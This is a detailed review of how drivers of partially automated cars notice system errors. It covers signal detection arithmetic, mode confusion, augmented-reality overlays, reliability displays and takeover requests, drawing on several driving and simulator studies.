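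| | Driver suspects an error | Driver suspects nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display is wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Display is correct | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,065 | 94,935 | 100,000 |

Only 70 of the 5,065 suspicions are right, or about 1.4%. Correct displays are so common that even a 5% false-alarm rate produces far more false suspicions than there are real errors, although the driver has not become worse at judging displays. A driver who checks every ten seconds would have 18 false suspicions an hour and encounter a real error about once every 2.8 hours.

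Few people would keep taking such suspicions seriously. If the driver becomes more cautious about suspecting an error, and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.001 with the same sensitivity, about 15% of suspicions are right. But the hit rate drops to about 0.18, so the driver misses more than four out of five real errors. A driver can therefore become much worse at catching display errors without becoming less able to see them. For half of the suspicions to be right at a hit rate of 0.70, the driver would need a d' of about 3.7, which probably requires a display whose errors are much easier to see.

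Whether caution is sensible depends on what mistakes cost. If p is the share of checks with a real error, the driver should suspect one when the evidence favours an error by at least this ratio:

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

At the original driver's threshold, the evidence is e^(d' × c), or about 3.4, times as likely when there is an error as when there isn't. With one error in 1,000 checks, that threshold is the best choice if a miss is about 300 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is reasonable if a false alarm only leads to another glance at the road. The same threshold would be a poor rule for braking hard on a motorway, where a false alarm could cause a crash.

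The driver can resolve this by treating a suspicion as a reason to check again. In the example, each independent sign of an error multiplies the odds of a real error by H/F, or 14. One sign raises the probability of a real error to 1.4%, two raise it to 16% and three to 73%. A second look at the same screen is not independent, since a frozen icon will look just as convincing again. The road and the feel of the car accelerating are much better sources. But a driver who waits for three such signs before acting would catch only about a third of real errors, and gathering the signs takes time.

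These figures illustrate the theory and don't estimate how often real displays fail. The theory also assumes that drivers make separate checks, but they take in the road continuously. Applying it to an experiment requires both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, but Stanton and colleagues calculated only the hit rate. A higher hit rate with one display could therefore mean that drivers saw more, or partly that they were more willing to report a change.

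### Whether more detail helps

Stanton and colleagues compared three displays. The first was an amber icon that lit up when the system was following a vehicle. The second used the same icon but flashed it red when the system picked up a new target. The third was a radar-like picture with a highlighted ball at the target's distance and direction.

The test of how well drivers could follow a change of target took place in a stationary car, because moving traffic would have been too dangerous. Several possible targets moved about in front of the car, and the drivers had to say which one the system had selected. They identified more of the changes with the radar picture than with either icon, and their results with the two icons did not differ reliably. Three drivers said they had not noticed the flashing at all, and two said it ended too quickly.

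The type of display did not reliably affect how quickly drivers reported events on the track. Stanton and colleagues think that drivers were probably responding to the feel of the car braking. Drivers rated the mental, physical and time demands of the radar picture higher than those of either icon. Its workload ratings were around the middle of the scale, while those for the icons were in the lower third. The position of the radar picture may explain some of this difference. It covered the navigation screen in the centre of the car, so drivers had to look further from the road than they did for the icons, which sat between the speedometer and the rev counter.

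Drivers' ability to identify the target differed between the displays, but their ratings of their own situation awareness did not. People who miss a change may not realize it, so asking them how aware they are is a poor way to test a display.

All three displays were truthful, so the experiment measured how well drivers noticed real changes in the system, not whether they could catch a display error. It does show how a truthful icon can mislead. Suppose a motorcycle pulls in behind the lead car and the system keeps tracking that car. The icon stays lit, and the driver may assume that the system has detected the motorcycle. A picture that shows the target's position lets the driver compare it with the road. But a false picture with that much detail might also be more convincing, and the experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

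Adding graphics to a display does not necessarily give the driver more information. Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation*, the full study behind the IIHS summary, used a simple and a complex version of the Mercedes instrument panel. The version made no difference to how well viewers recognised that the cruise control had detected a vehicle, changed speed or initially failed to detect a vehicle. On this car, the larger picture of a lead vehicle in the centre of the panel means the same as the small icon, so it may add little.

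The orientation that helped viewers recognise inactive lane centring probably taught them which icon to watch. The steering-wheel icon turns from green to grey when road conditions make lane centring inactive, sometimes after a brief yellow flash. Both the orientation and the layout changed which parts of the panel viewers relied on, and those who used the relevant parts were more accurate. Mueller and colleagues also found that people understood lasting statuses better than changes that might require action. These viewers were watching video clips, so a driver who also has to watch traffic would probably do worse.

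### Mistaking the mode

Drivers can also mistake the system's mode when the display is correct. Van der Ploeg and colleagues review several studies of this mode confusion on real roads. Mica Endsley recorded six months of driving a Tesla Model S and found that mode confusion was the most frequent problem. The automation lever sat just below the indicator lever, and several times the car sped up when Endsley meant to signal a lane change. Banks and colleagues found that drivers often mistook the mode even when they were alert and keen to stay in control.

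Wilson and colleagues, also testing a Model S, recorded drivers who thought the car was steering when it was only controlling its speed, or doing neither. The drivers often discovered the mistake because a researcher prompted them or the car did something unexpected, rather than by reading the display. One man had a correct display in plain view, but he noticed that the large blue Autopilot symbol was missing only after he realised that he was having to steer.

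Van der Ploeg and colleagues also drove a BMW 740d, which has modes from Level 0 to Level 3, on roads around Düsseldorf. They were trying out a method for assessing displays and made no controlled comparison. From the manual, they expected the car to switch to hands-free Level 2 driving by itself. Instead, the panel showed that the mode was ready, and the car switched only when the driver let go of the wheel. Chevrolet tells its drivers to wait for the light before letting go, so a habit learned in one car could be wrong in the other. The BMW manual also described green lights on the steering wheel for assisted driving. The testers had enabled them, but the wheel lit up only for takeover requests, so a driver relying on those lights could have concluded that the assistance was off.

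In a Level 3 test, the traffic ahead pulled away seconds after the system came on, and the car issued a takeover request. The driver pressed the accelerator to the floor while touching the wheel only lightly, and the car did not respond to the pedal. Under the UN rules for this type of system, pressing the accelerator ends automated driving only if the driver is also holding the wheel. The driver thought he had taken control, but the system was still driving. On another occasion, the windscreen display showed that the system was "ending soon", without a countdown. The driver took this for an early reminder, but he was watching the road and responded promptly to the takeover request.

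Clearer displays may not be enough to prevent such mistakes. Novakazi and colleagues had 16 people drive a Volvo with two automated modes on a public road near Gothenburg. Level 2 was the car's own system, and a hidden driver in the back seat simulated Level 3. Each participant used an older display and a redesigned one that stated the driver's responsibilities more explicitly. The researchers counted 25 cases of mode confusion among eight participants. Some drivers let go of the wheel in Level 2, while others went on supervising in Level 3, when they did not have to. The researchers attributed 24 of the 25 cases to a misunderstanding of what each system was for, although they had explained both systems before the drive.

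Ten cases occurred with the older display and 15 with the redesigned one. The study did not directly compare the displays, and a few confused drivers could account for the difference, so the higher count does not show that the redesign made things worse. Assigning each case to a single cause also required judgement. Van der Ploeg and colleagues caution that mode confusion is hard to isolate, because a slow or inappropriate response can equally come from distraction or a high workload. The Volvo researchers avoided some of that difficulty by having drivers think aloud, so they could hear what a driver believed as well as see what the driver did.

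## Displays that show what the car sees and plans to do

An augmented-reality head-up display projects markings on the windscreen that appear to lie on the road scene ahead, such as a box around each pedestrian the system has detected or a line along the path it has planned. The driver can see the markings and the road together without looking down at the instrument panel. Because the markings attract attention, the driver may overlook a pedestrian the system has missed and therefore not marked.

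### How an overlay can expose a silent failure

Together, the boxes and the path can show a driver roughly what has gone wrong.

| Box around the pedestrian | Drawn path | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Stops short or goes round | The system has detected the pedestrian and plans to avoid them |
| Yes | Runs through the pedestrian | The plan is wrong, or the pedestrian will have moved by then |
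| No | Runs through the pedestrian | The system has probably missed the pedestrian |
| No | Stops short or goes round | The display has left out a box, or the car is avoiding something else |

A missing box is hard to notice, like any omission. A planned path drawn through a pedestrian is easier to spot because the line leads the eye to where the collision would happen. But the line is short. In their simulator study, Wang and colleagues drew it three to five seconds ahead, which is 42 to 69 metres at 50 km/h. A plain line also shows where the car will go but not when, so a line through someone halfway across the road may be harmless if they will have crossed before the car arrives. Wang and colleagues added a shaded area to show the car's margin for braking and steering.

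Neither overlay helps much with a hazard that the driver can't see. If a child is standing behind a parked van, the display shows no box around the child and a path straight past the van, just as a correct display would if no one were there. The driver can see the error only when the child steps out.

Several experiments suggest that showing the car's future path helps. In a simulator study summarised by the US Department of Transportation (2024), two displays that pointed out the car's future position reduced collisions by 56% to 90%. Drivers with one version had their hands on the wheel 4.02 seconds before the collision would have happened, compared with 2.20 seconds for the other. The extra 1.8 seconds could be valuable, although holding the wheel is not yet a takeover.

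Two other studies examined failures in partially automated cars. In *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*, Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023) studied silent failures, and Wang and colleagues cite their work as showing that the projected path improved takeovers. In *Augmented Reality Head-Up Display*, Feierle, Schlichtherle and Bengler (2021) compared an augmented-reality display with a conventional one during malfunctions in urban driving and concluded that the augmented-reality display had more potential to prevent crashes. Drivers trusted it more, spent a smaller share of their time looking at the instrument panel, and reported about the same workload. But many drivers crashed with either display, and Feierle and colleagues argue that urban systems need an additional fallback.

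### A simulator test of boxes and paths

Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of these overlays. Their 48 drivers were 23 to 42 years old and already familiar with driver assistance. Each drove with one of four displays (no overlay, boxes, the planned path, or both), either by day or by night, so each of the eight groups had six drivers.

Every driver faced the same six silent failures. Three involved hazards in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out and a construction zone. The other three involved hazards hidden at first: cross-traffic behind trees and fences, a pedestrian behind an advertising board and another behind a parked car. If the driver had an overlay, it showed the error during each failure.

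After each event, the drivers rated their situation awareness, their trust in the system and how safe they had felt. The researchers recorded whether the driver took over before the collision and how much time was left, which they call the lead time. The table shows the statistically reliable differences.

| Measure | Effect of the display | Night compared with day | Visible hazards compared with hidden ones |
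|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness (average 5.2) | Boxes: 0.61 points higher than no overlay and 0.45 higher than boxes with a path | 0.25 points lower | No reliable difference |
| Trust (average 45.7) | Path: 15.5 points higher than no overlay. Boxes with a path: 20.8 higher | 7.6 points lower | 8.2 points higher |
| Takeover success | No reliable difference | Odds about 15 times lower | Odds about 9 times higher |
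| Lead time (average 1.1 s) | No reliable difference | 0.59 s shorter | 1.06 s longer |

Boxes made drivers feel more aware of the situation, raising their awareness ratings by 0.61 points, a moderate gain given that ratings ranged from 2.3 to 7. Adding the path to the boxes seems to have cancelled much of that gain. Wang and colleagues suggest that the combined picture was too cluttered, but with only 12 drivers per display, a few unusual drivers could also have produced the difference.

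More worryingly, drivers who saw the planned path trusted the system more than drivers with no overlay, even though they rated their trust just after the system had failed and the path had shown the failure. They may have valued being able to predict what the system would do, even when it was dangerous. That could still encourage overtrust in everyday driving, where the path is nearly always right.

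Lighting and visibility affected whether drivers took over far more than the display did. If drivers took over in 97% of daytime events, for example, odds 15 times lower would mean they took over in about 68% at night. The traffic and the timing of the hazards were identical by day and by night, so drivers probably did worse at night because they saw less. A driver who hasn't seen a pedestrian in the dark also can't notice that the overlay hasn't drawn a box around them.

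In the study by Wang and colleagues, drivers' awareness ratings were lower at night, but the discussion section describes drivers as more aware at night and calls this a "night-time vigilance effect". Sensors on the drivers' forearms and calves did detect muscle activity more often at night, so drivers may have been more ready to move without feeling better informed.

The overlays may have improved takeover success even though the study found no reliable difference between displays. The researchers estimated that they had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. For the same reason, they did not test whether an overlay helped more by day than by night, or more with visible hazards than with hidden ones. Those comparisons would be the most useful for deciding when to show an overlay.

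### Whether awareness explains the takeovers

An overlay could still help indirectly if it makes drivers more aware and more aware drivers are more likely to take over. Wang and colleagues tested this with a path analysis, a statistical model that splits the display's effect on takeovers into indirect and direct effects. The indirect effect is the display's effect on awareness multiplied by the effect of awareness on takeovers, and the direct effect is the remainder.

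For boxes, the two steps were 0.840 and 0.512, which multiply to give an indirect effect of 0.43. The effect is measured in units of a driver's underlying tendency to take over. The last column below adds the two parts, a sum that Wang and colleagues do not calculate.

| Overlay | Indirect effect, through awareness | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Path | 0.33 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
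| Boxes and path | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

All three indirect effects were statistically reliable, and none of the direct effects were. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the overlays work mainly by raising awareness. That is a reasonable reading for boxes, whose total effect of 0.44 would raise a takeover rate of 80% to roughly 90%, a gain well worth having. For the path alone, the estimated benefit through awareness disappears once the direct effect is included. The direct effects are also very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for boxes runs from −0.68 to 0.70, so the data are compatible with a direct harm large enough to cancel the benefit.

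The awareness explanation is uncertain for other reasons too. The drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had ended. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may well remember having been alert, in which case the takeover raised the awareness rating, rather than awareness leading to the takeover. The researchers could assign displays to drivers but not levels of awareness, so an attentive driver might score highly on both awareness and takeovers whatever the display. In a separate analysis, the link between awareness and takeover success differed between displays, but the path model assumes it is the same for all of them.

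The brain recordings give the ratings some independent support. Drivers who reported more awareness had weaker alpha waves at the back of the head, a pattern that neuroscientists associate with visual attention. But the relationship was weak, and the statistical model that included it explained only about 5% of the variation in alpha power.

The evidence on lead time is weaker still. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.157 seconds more lead time. If boxes add 0.61 points, that corresponds to about a tenth of a second, or 1.3 metres at 50 km/h. In the path model, the indirect benefit of boxes is somewhat larger, at 0.17 (apparently in seconds), but on one standard measure the model fits the data worse than the researchers' own guidelines allow. Showing only the planned path had a borderline indirect effect on lead time, and showing it together with boxes had no reliable indirect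 effect.

### How far the simulator results carry over

Practising on a silent failure beforehand made the drivers watchful and taught them what a missing box or a misplaced path meant. An owner would have to learn this from a manual or a near miss. The drivers then met six more failures, about one every five minutes, whereas an owner might drive for months without seeing one. The results therefore probably show how well overlays work for people who understand them and expect failures.

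The simulator also paused at each takeover, so a driver could take over successfully but too late to avoid the hazard. The average lead time was 1.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers about 15 metres. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², it needs 12 metres to stop. A driver with the average lead time would have just stopped in time, but many drivers with less would have hit the hazard, although some might have steered round it.

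Drivers sometimes took over when there was no hazard. Wang and colleagues classed these as error takeovers and let the drive continue, but they analysed only takeovers during the failures. Without a false-alarm rate, a higher takeover rate during failures could mean that drivers were better at detecting them or just more willing to intervene.

Some of the data are also unaccounted for. With 48 drivers and six events each, there should have been 288 results, but the published summary covers only 218, of which 186 were successful takeovers. Wang and colleagues don't explain the gap. Sensor faults might, since the summary includes brain and muscle recordings, but that is a guess. The statistical tests of awareness and lead time appear to use more than 218 results, so they include events that the summary leaves out. The success rate in the summary is 85%, but it would be 65% if none of the 70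 missing events had ended in a successful takeover and 89% if all of them had. The effect on the comparison between displays depends on which groups lost the most data.

Finally, the simulated overlays were better than those a real windscreen can currently show. The researchers added them frame by frame to a recorded view of the road. The head-up display in the test-track study below had a 15-degree field of view, or 7.5 degrees to each side if centred on the road ahead. A pedestrian 20 metres ahead and 5 metres to one side is 14 degrees off centre. That display couldn't have drawn a box around them even if the car had detected them, so a driver would need to know where the display ends before treating a missing box as a failure.

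### Looking at a hazard without noticing it

An overlay keeps the driver's eyes on the windscreen, but the driver may still miss what is behind the markings. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard measured it on a closed test road in Virginia in *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDs* (2025), with 24 people driving manually at 56 km/h behind another car. The drivers read text messages aloud from a head-up display while looking out for the lead car's high-mounted brake light, a child-sized mannequin and a small grey target by the roadside.

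The drivers missed 42 of 576 events and responded late to 18. Eye-tracking data were available for 55 of these 60 events, and in 33 of those the driver had looked at the object but never reported it. The object was the brake light in 29 of those cases and the small target in four; no driver missed the child. Longer messages made drivers less likely to detect an object. The odds of detection were about three times as high with no message as with a one-line message, and more than five times as high as with a three-line message. Drivers also detected objects later, at an average of 35 metres with the longest messages and 46 metres with none, a difference of about 0.7 seconds at their speed.

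The brake light came on directly ahead, in the same part of the view as the text. This overlap may be why drivers missed the light so often, but it also makes the eye-tracking harder to interpret. A driver reading a message that overlaps the lead car appears to be looking at the brake light, even if their eyes are focused on the text, about three metres away.

Unlike boxes and paths, the text messages had to be read aloud, which takes effort. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard think their display caused so many misses partly because the text was neither attached to objects on the road nor relevant to driving. They cite two studies in which boxes around hazards made inattentional blindness less likely, so a correct box probably helps drivers notice the object inside it. It is still unclear how boxes affect whether drivers notice objects outside them.

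In an early NASA study, two of eight pilots using a head-up display failed to notice an aircraft moving onto their runway. Later research reviewed by de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard suggests that symbols aligned with the outside world reduce this problem. But a tunnel drawn in the sky for the pilot to follow appears to increase it. The tunnel strongly guides attention but corresponds to nothing outside the aircraft. A planned path on a windscreen resembles that tunnel, except that a supervising driver only has to watch the path, not steer along it. That might leave more attention for the road, or it might make it easier to watch only the path.

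### Boxes in light and heavy traffic

The value of a correct box also depends on what else is in view. *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested 20 drivers in a Level 2 simulator. The simulated car stopped at junctions, and at some of them boxes appeared around selected cars and pedestrians. The researchers then froze the scene, hid all the road users and asked the driver where each had been. This tests awareness more directly than a questionnaire because the answers can be checked against the scene.

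Drivers remembered 60% of the objects marked with boxes and 52% of the same kinds of object without boxes, but the difference was not reliable. Boxes had larger effects on awareness of particular objects, some positive and some negative. In light traffic, with about five road users in view, boxes clearly improved awareness of a distant pedestrian crossing ahead, who was easy to overlook. In dense traffic, with about ten, drivers were less aware of two cars in the centre of the view when those cars had boxes. Gao and colleagues suggest that the cars were already obvious, so the boxes only added to the driver's workload.

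The finding for the pedestrian is strong, but those for the cars are weaker because the researchers compared eight targets at two traffic densities, and about one of those 16 comparisons would look significant by chance. They asked only about noticing, not about taking over, and did not report whether boxes on some objects made drivers forget the others.

More recent work on head-up displays also suggests that the benefit depends on the scene. *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* (Zhou, Luo and Kaner, 2025) compared three displays in a simulated partially automated car with 18 young drivers. One showed a simple picture of the lane lines and the driver's own car, another showed a moving picture of the surrounding traffic, and the third drew markings directly on the road scene. The markings on the road worked best in complex scenes, and their advantage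 shrank in simpler ones. The moving traffic picture attracted the most glances. Drivers took over more slowly with it than with the markings on the road, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). The car asked the drivers to take over, so the experiment tested how well they prepared for a request, not whether they would catch an error by themselves.

Complex scenes favored the augmented-reality display in Zhou's experiment, while dense traffic reduced the benefit of boxes in Gao's. These results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Zhou and colleagues compared ways of showing information, and a picture that the driver has to match to a busy road may be harder to use than markings on the road itself. Gao and colleagues compared boxes with no boxes.

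### When the marking itself is wrong

A box can also appear in the wrong place, or a path can draw the driver's eye away from the hazard. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of misleading cues in a visual search task with no driving. The 56 participants wore augmented-reality headsets and looked for a particular block model among 48 in a room. The cue was an arrow pointing to the target, a small map marking its position or a picture of it. For half the participants, 17% of trials had no target, and the cue indicated a similar model instead. The researchers had warned these participants that the cues might be unreliable.

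Participants got 89% of trials right when the arrow was correct and 13% when it was wrong. The picture helped them less when it was correct (80%) but misled them less when it was wrong (43%). The map misled them about as much as the arrow. Participants took longer when the cues were wrong, so some of them evidently had doubts.

The arrow showed people where to look, and most of them accepted what they found there. With the picture, they had to search for themselves and could compare each candidate with it. On a car display, a drawn path gives the driver something to compare with the road, but a bright box around one pedestrian mainly directs the eye, as the arrow did.

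The experiment provides less evidence about missing boxes, because Warden and colleagues still showed some cue on the trials where the cueing was wrong. But they also review earlier research with soldiers, in which augmented-reality cues made people less likely to detect more important threats that had no cue. A driver whose display marks three pedestrians and misses a fourth is in a similar situation. The soldiers were searching for targets, not supervising a car, so the size of the effect may be quite different on the road.

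### How much to mark

The findings on clutter suggest that displays should mark fewer things, and Gao and colleagues recommend highlighting selectively. But selective highlighting makes silent failures harder to catch, because a missing box shows that the system has missed something only if the display normally marks everything the system detects.

Suppose that the system misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the display draws a box around every pedestrian the system detects, any pedestrian without a box is one the system has missed. Now suppose that the display leaves out 10% of detected pedestrians to reduce clutter. Out of 1,000 pedestrians, about 100 detected pedestrians and one missed pedestrian will have no box. The driver would be right to ignore almost every missing box. These figures are invented, but any display that marks only the objects classed as important will have this problem.

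Showing the car's planned path avoids some of the difficulty, because a single line can reveal a conflict with any object in the way, whether or not the object has a box drawn around it. A path may be the better overlay for a crowded street, provided that the driver can see the hazard and keeps looking beyond the line. The experiments do not settle this, since the trajectory displays summarised by the US Department of Transportation reduced collisions, but Wang and colleagues found higher trust with the path and no reliable improvement in takeovers.

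Drivers' preferences are a poor basis for deciding what these displays should show. In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) let an algorithm adjust overlays according to ratings from 74 people in an online study over three days. Continued adjustment improved trust, perceived safety and the other ratings. Improving these ratings is a sensible goal for the Level 4 car in the study, whose passengers do not have to supervise. In a Level 2 car, the same method could produce an overlay that drivers like and trust but that makes them less likely to notice a pedestrian it has not marked.

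A better test would have people drive for a long time with a correct overlay, then leave one visible pedestrian unmarked among several marked ones. Comparing these drivers with others who had no overlay would show whether the boxes around the other pedestrians made the unmarked one stand out or drew attention away from it.

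## Displays of reliability and requests to take over

Boxes and planned paths show what the system has detected and where it is heading, but the driver still has to judge whether it can handle the situation. Other displays help more directly with that judgment. A reliability display continuously shows how close the system is to its limits or how certain its sensor readings are. A takeover request appears only when the driver needs to take over. A traffic display shows surrounding vehicles and marks developing conflicts, so the driver can judge what the system will soon have to handle.

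All of these can mislead, either by giving no sign of a failure or by warning of one that isn't there. The table gives the driver's likely response in each case.

| Display | When it is right | When it gives no sign of a failure | When it warns without cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits or certainty | The driver sees the safety margin shrinking and steps in early | A reassuring reading persuades the driver to leave the system on | The driver switches off a system that was coping |
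| Takeover request | The driver looks up and takes control | A driver who is waiting for the request does nothing | The driver takes over needlessly, or hesitates at the next request |
| Surrounding traffic | The driver sees a conflict forming and prepares | The driver overlooks a vehicle missing from the picture | The driver checks the road, finds no conflict and pays less attention to the picture |

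Most driving experiments have tested accurate displays. The evidence on silence and false warnings comes largely from research on alarms in other kinds of work.

### Showing the limits all the time

Adaptive cruise control can brake only so hard. *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006) presents a display designed to show drivers that limit. In a simulator, 24 people steered while the cruise control managed the speed (Level 1), using at most a third of the car's braking power. Half of the drivers had a small dashboard screen showing a yellow shape. The shape moved down as the time gap to the car in front shrank, grew taller as a collision came nearer and grew wider as the closing speed rose. It was a triangle, like a yield sign, unless the car in front was pulling away. Dashed lines marked where the cruise control would reach its braking limit.

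In heavy traffic, the car in front repeatedly braked harder than the cruise control could. Drivers with the display braked more often in response and reacted faster to the more severe failures. All five collisions involved drivers without the display. Seppelt and Lee also identified 11 occasions, nearly all in traffic, when a driver disengaged the system before the worst failures. Nine of these involved drivers with the display. Because these are counts of events rather than drivers, and each group had 12 drivers, one or two drivers could be responsible for much of the difference.

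The display did not help in rain, when the simulated radar lost the car in front for up to 5.3 seconds at a time and the driver's car sped up towards 89 km/h. The shape faded from yellow to grey as the rain got heavier, to show that the reading was becoming less reliable. It froze during each dropout and jumped to its new position when the radar recovered. By the end of the longest dropouts, the real gap had shrunk from 1.5 seconds to about 0.9, but the shape still showed the old gap.

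Seppelt and Lee conclude that the fading colour hid the freezing, which was the actual sign of a failure. A better design might remove the shape during a dropout, because even a faint triangle indicates a definite gap to the driver. Drivers used the cruise control so little in the rain that only 46 braking responses could be analysed, and the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

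Seppelt and Lee argue that informing drivers may work better than warning them. They found that a continuous display can be better than none, but did not test a warning. They also addressed the common objection that a constantly changing display will overload drivers. In the rain, drivers with the display answered spoken questions in an average of 2.9 seconds, against 4.1 seconds for drivers without it, and were no less accurate. But answering spoken questions does not occupy the driver's eyes, as using a phone does. The cruise control could also fail up to 44 times in a 20-minute drive, which gave drivers far more reason to watch the screen than an owner would have. Seppelt and Lee's later paper, *Keeping the driver in the loop* (2019), adds the condition that designers must attend to the visual and mental demands of continuous feedback.

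*Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019), a University of Toronto thesis, compared takeover requests with reliability displays in a driving simulator. Drivers using speed control and lane keeping (Level 2) received either a request six seconds before a failure or a continuous reliability display. Both improved takeovers compared with no display. When visible cues on the road suggested that a failure might be coming, drivers appeared to take over sooner and better with the reliability display than with the request, perhaps because they could connect a falling reading with something they could see. Hopkins also gave the request before failures that had no outward signs. A real car could do that only if it detected the coming failure itself, so the result doesn't carry over to silent failures, which the car doesn't detect.

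### Takeover requests and watching the road

*In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, by He, Kanaan and Donmez, reports a second Toronto experiment, on what drivers do before a request to take over arrives. In a Level 2 simulator, 24 novice and 24 experienced drivers each had one of three displays and could do a word-matching task on a touchscreen whenever they liked.

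- The basic display showed only whether the system was on.
- The second display added takeover requests and information on the system's capability. Up to four green bars on the road ahead showed how hard the car in front could brake before the cruise control would be unable to cope. Four bars meant that it could handle even a sudden stop. The bars turned orange when the car in front braked and the system could manage, and red, with a brake icon and three beeps, when the driver had to take over.
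- The third display had all of this and a small picture, in the corner of the windscreen, of the vehicles involved in a developing conflict and the paths they might take.

Each driver met eight events, all with early signs on the road. The system could handle four of them by itself. In one type, a slow tractor forced a line of four cars to brake one after another. The signs were visible for about 37 seconds before the car directly ahead braked and the takeover request came. In the other types, the signs appeared roughly 10 to 13 seconds ahead. A driver who waited for the request therefore lost a lot of time.

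The table compares the two fuller displays with the basic one.

| Measure | Requests and capability | Requests, capability and traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of acting or preparing before the event | 3.8 times lower | 2.6 times higher |
| Time before first looking at the signs on the road | Longer | No reliable difference |
| Share of time on the side task once the signs appeared | Higher | Lower |
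| Smallest gap when the driver had to act | Longer | Longer still |
| Smallest gap when the system could cope | Shorter | No reliable difference |
| Trust, on a 7-point scale | 1.6 points higher | 0.9 points higher |

If drivers with the basic display had anticipated 20% of events, these odds would mean about 6% for drivers with takeover requests and capability information, and about 39% for drivers who also had the traffic picture. None of the 16 drivers with only requests and capability information intervened before any of their 128 events. Some moved a hand or foot into position and then waited for the request. The University of Toronto's engineering faculty quotes Donmez as saying that takeover requests "can give people a false sense of security".

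Yet when these drivers had to act, they kept a longer gap than drivers with the basic display. Responding to the request seems to have more than made up for their lack of anticipation. That benefit depended on the request, which came every time a driver needed it.

The traffic picture restored drivers' anticipation without making them look at the signs on the road any more than the basic display did. It may have helped them understand what they saw, and may also have warned them earlier. He and colleagues kept the picture on throughout the drive so that drivers would not just react when it appeared, but the software drew only vehicles relevant to a conflict, so a new vehicle in the picture signalled a conflict ahead. The simulator supplied this information perfectly, whereas a real car would rely heavily on data transmitted by other vehicles and roadside equipment, and might leave out a vehicle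 that transmitted nothing.

The effect on anticipation is large, but three raters judged anticipation from videos. They did not know how experienced each driver was, but they could probably tell from the view of the road which display the driver had. The eye-tracking results don't depend on the raters' judgement, and they also show that drivers with requests and capability information paid less attention to the road. The experiment cannot show whether the requests or the green bars caused this, because no group had only one of them. No group had the traffic picture alone either.

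### What a request should tell the driver

A request to take over can be a sound, a light or a vibration, and it can also indicate what the driver should do. Rodriguez Paras and Ferris (2023), in *Countermeasures to Detect and Combat Inattention While Driving Partially Automated Systems*, tested these choices with 24 people in a desktop simulator. The simulated car steered and controlled its speed while the drivers supervised it and played a puzzle game. The automation failed six times, four times with a cue two to three seconds ahead and twice without one. Depending on the group, the cue was a red light, a beeping alarm or a vibration on the arms and legs. Simple cues signaled a failure, and more complex ones also indicated whether the steering or the pedals would fail.

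Neither the type of cue nor its complexity measurably affected reaction times or crashes. But drivers reacted much faster to failures with cues, typically in under 5 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 seconds for those without. The cue's head start is too short to explain that difference, but the type of failure might explain some of it. Every driver faced the same failures in the same order. The two without cues were a complete failure with boxes on the road and a pedal failure on a bend, and a driver may take a while to notice that a car has stopped controlling its speed. Rodriguez Paras and Ferris describe the difference as a clear pattern but report no statistical test of it.

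The lack of a difference between cue types is weak evidence that they work equally well, since each combination of type and complexity had only about four drivers. A laboratory study suggests that the benefit of a more specific request could be small. In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026) showed 45 people videos of a car driving itself, to simulate Level 3. A cue then signalled that they should get ready, and in some trials it also indicated whether they would have to change lane or speed. They responded by pressing a button.

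The specific cue made responses about 40 milliseconds faster, which is roughly one metre of travel at 100 km/h. Berger and colleagues suspected it might backfire if something, such as a phone call, interrupted the driver just after the request. In half the trials, they made participants judge whether a string of letters was a word before responding to the driving task. With the interruption, the advantage shrank from 50 milliseconds to 37. The responses were well-practised button presses, and a driver who has to look up and make sense of a real road might gain more from a specific request.

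A specific request can also be wrong, for example if it directs the driver to the pedals when the steering has failed. Neither study included such errors. The misleading arrows in Warden and colleagues' search task suggest that a wrong instruction could well do more harm than a plain alarm.

Adding more signals does not necessarily help. The UK government's evidence review *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems* recommends feedback through several senses. Van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger (2016), in *Supporting the changing driver's task*, tested this with 37 people using a simulated Level 2 system for traffic jams. One version used only sounds, and another added an icon behind the steering wheel. The third combined the sounds with lights around the wheel and along the edges of the windscreen, and made the seat vibrate when the driver had to intervene.

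| Measure | Sound only | Sound and icon | Sound, lights and vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a visual alert where two roads merged | Not tested | 9 of 22 (41%) | 19 of 23 (83%) |
| Crashed when they had to intervene | 7 of 48 (15%) | 6 of 47 (13%) | 10 of 49 (20%) |
| Average time to take over after the car lost its lead vehicle | 4.3 s | 4.9 s | 5.3 s |

When neither version used sound or vibration, the lights were clearly better than the icon at drawing attention to a hazard. The differences in crashes and takeover times were not statistically reliable, and they gave no sign that the extra signals helped drivers intervene. Seventeen participants said the version with lights and vibration was too much, and van den Beukel and colleagues suspect it startled some of them. Most participants still preferred it. A gentle light may suit long periods of supervision, with a simpler signal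 for when the driver has to act.

### False warnings and missed warnings

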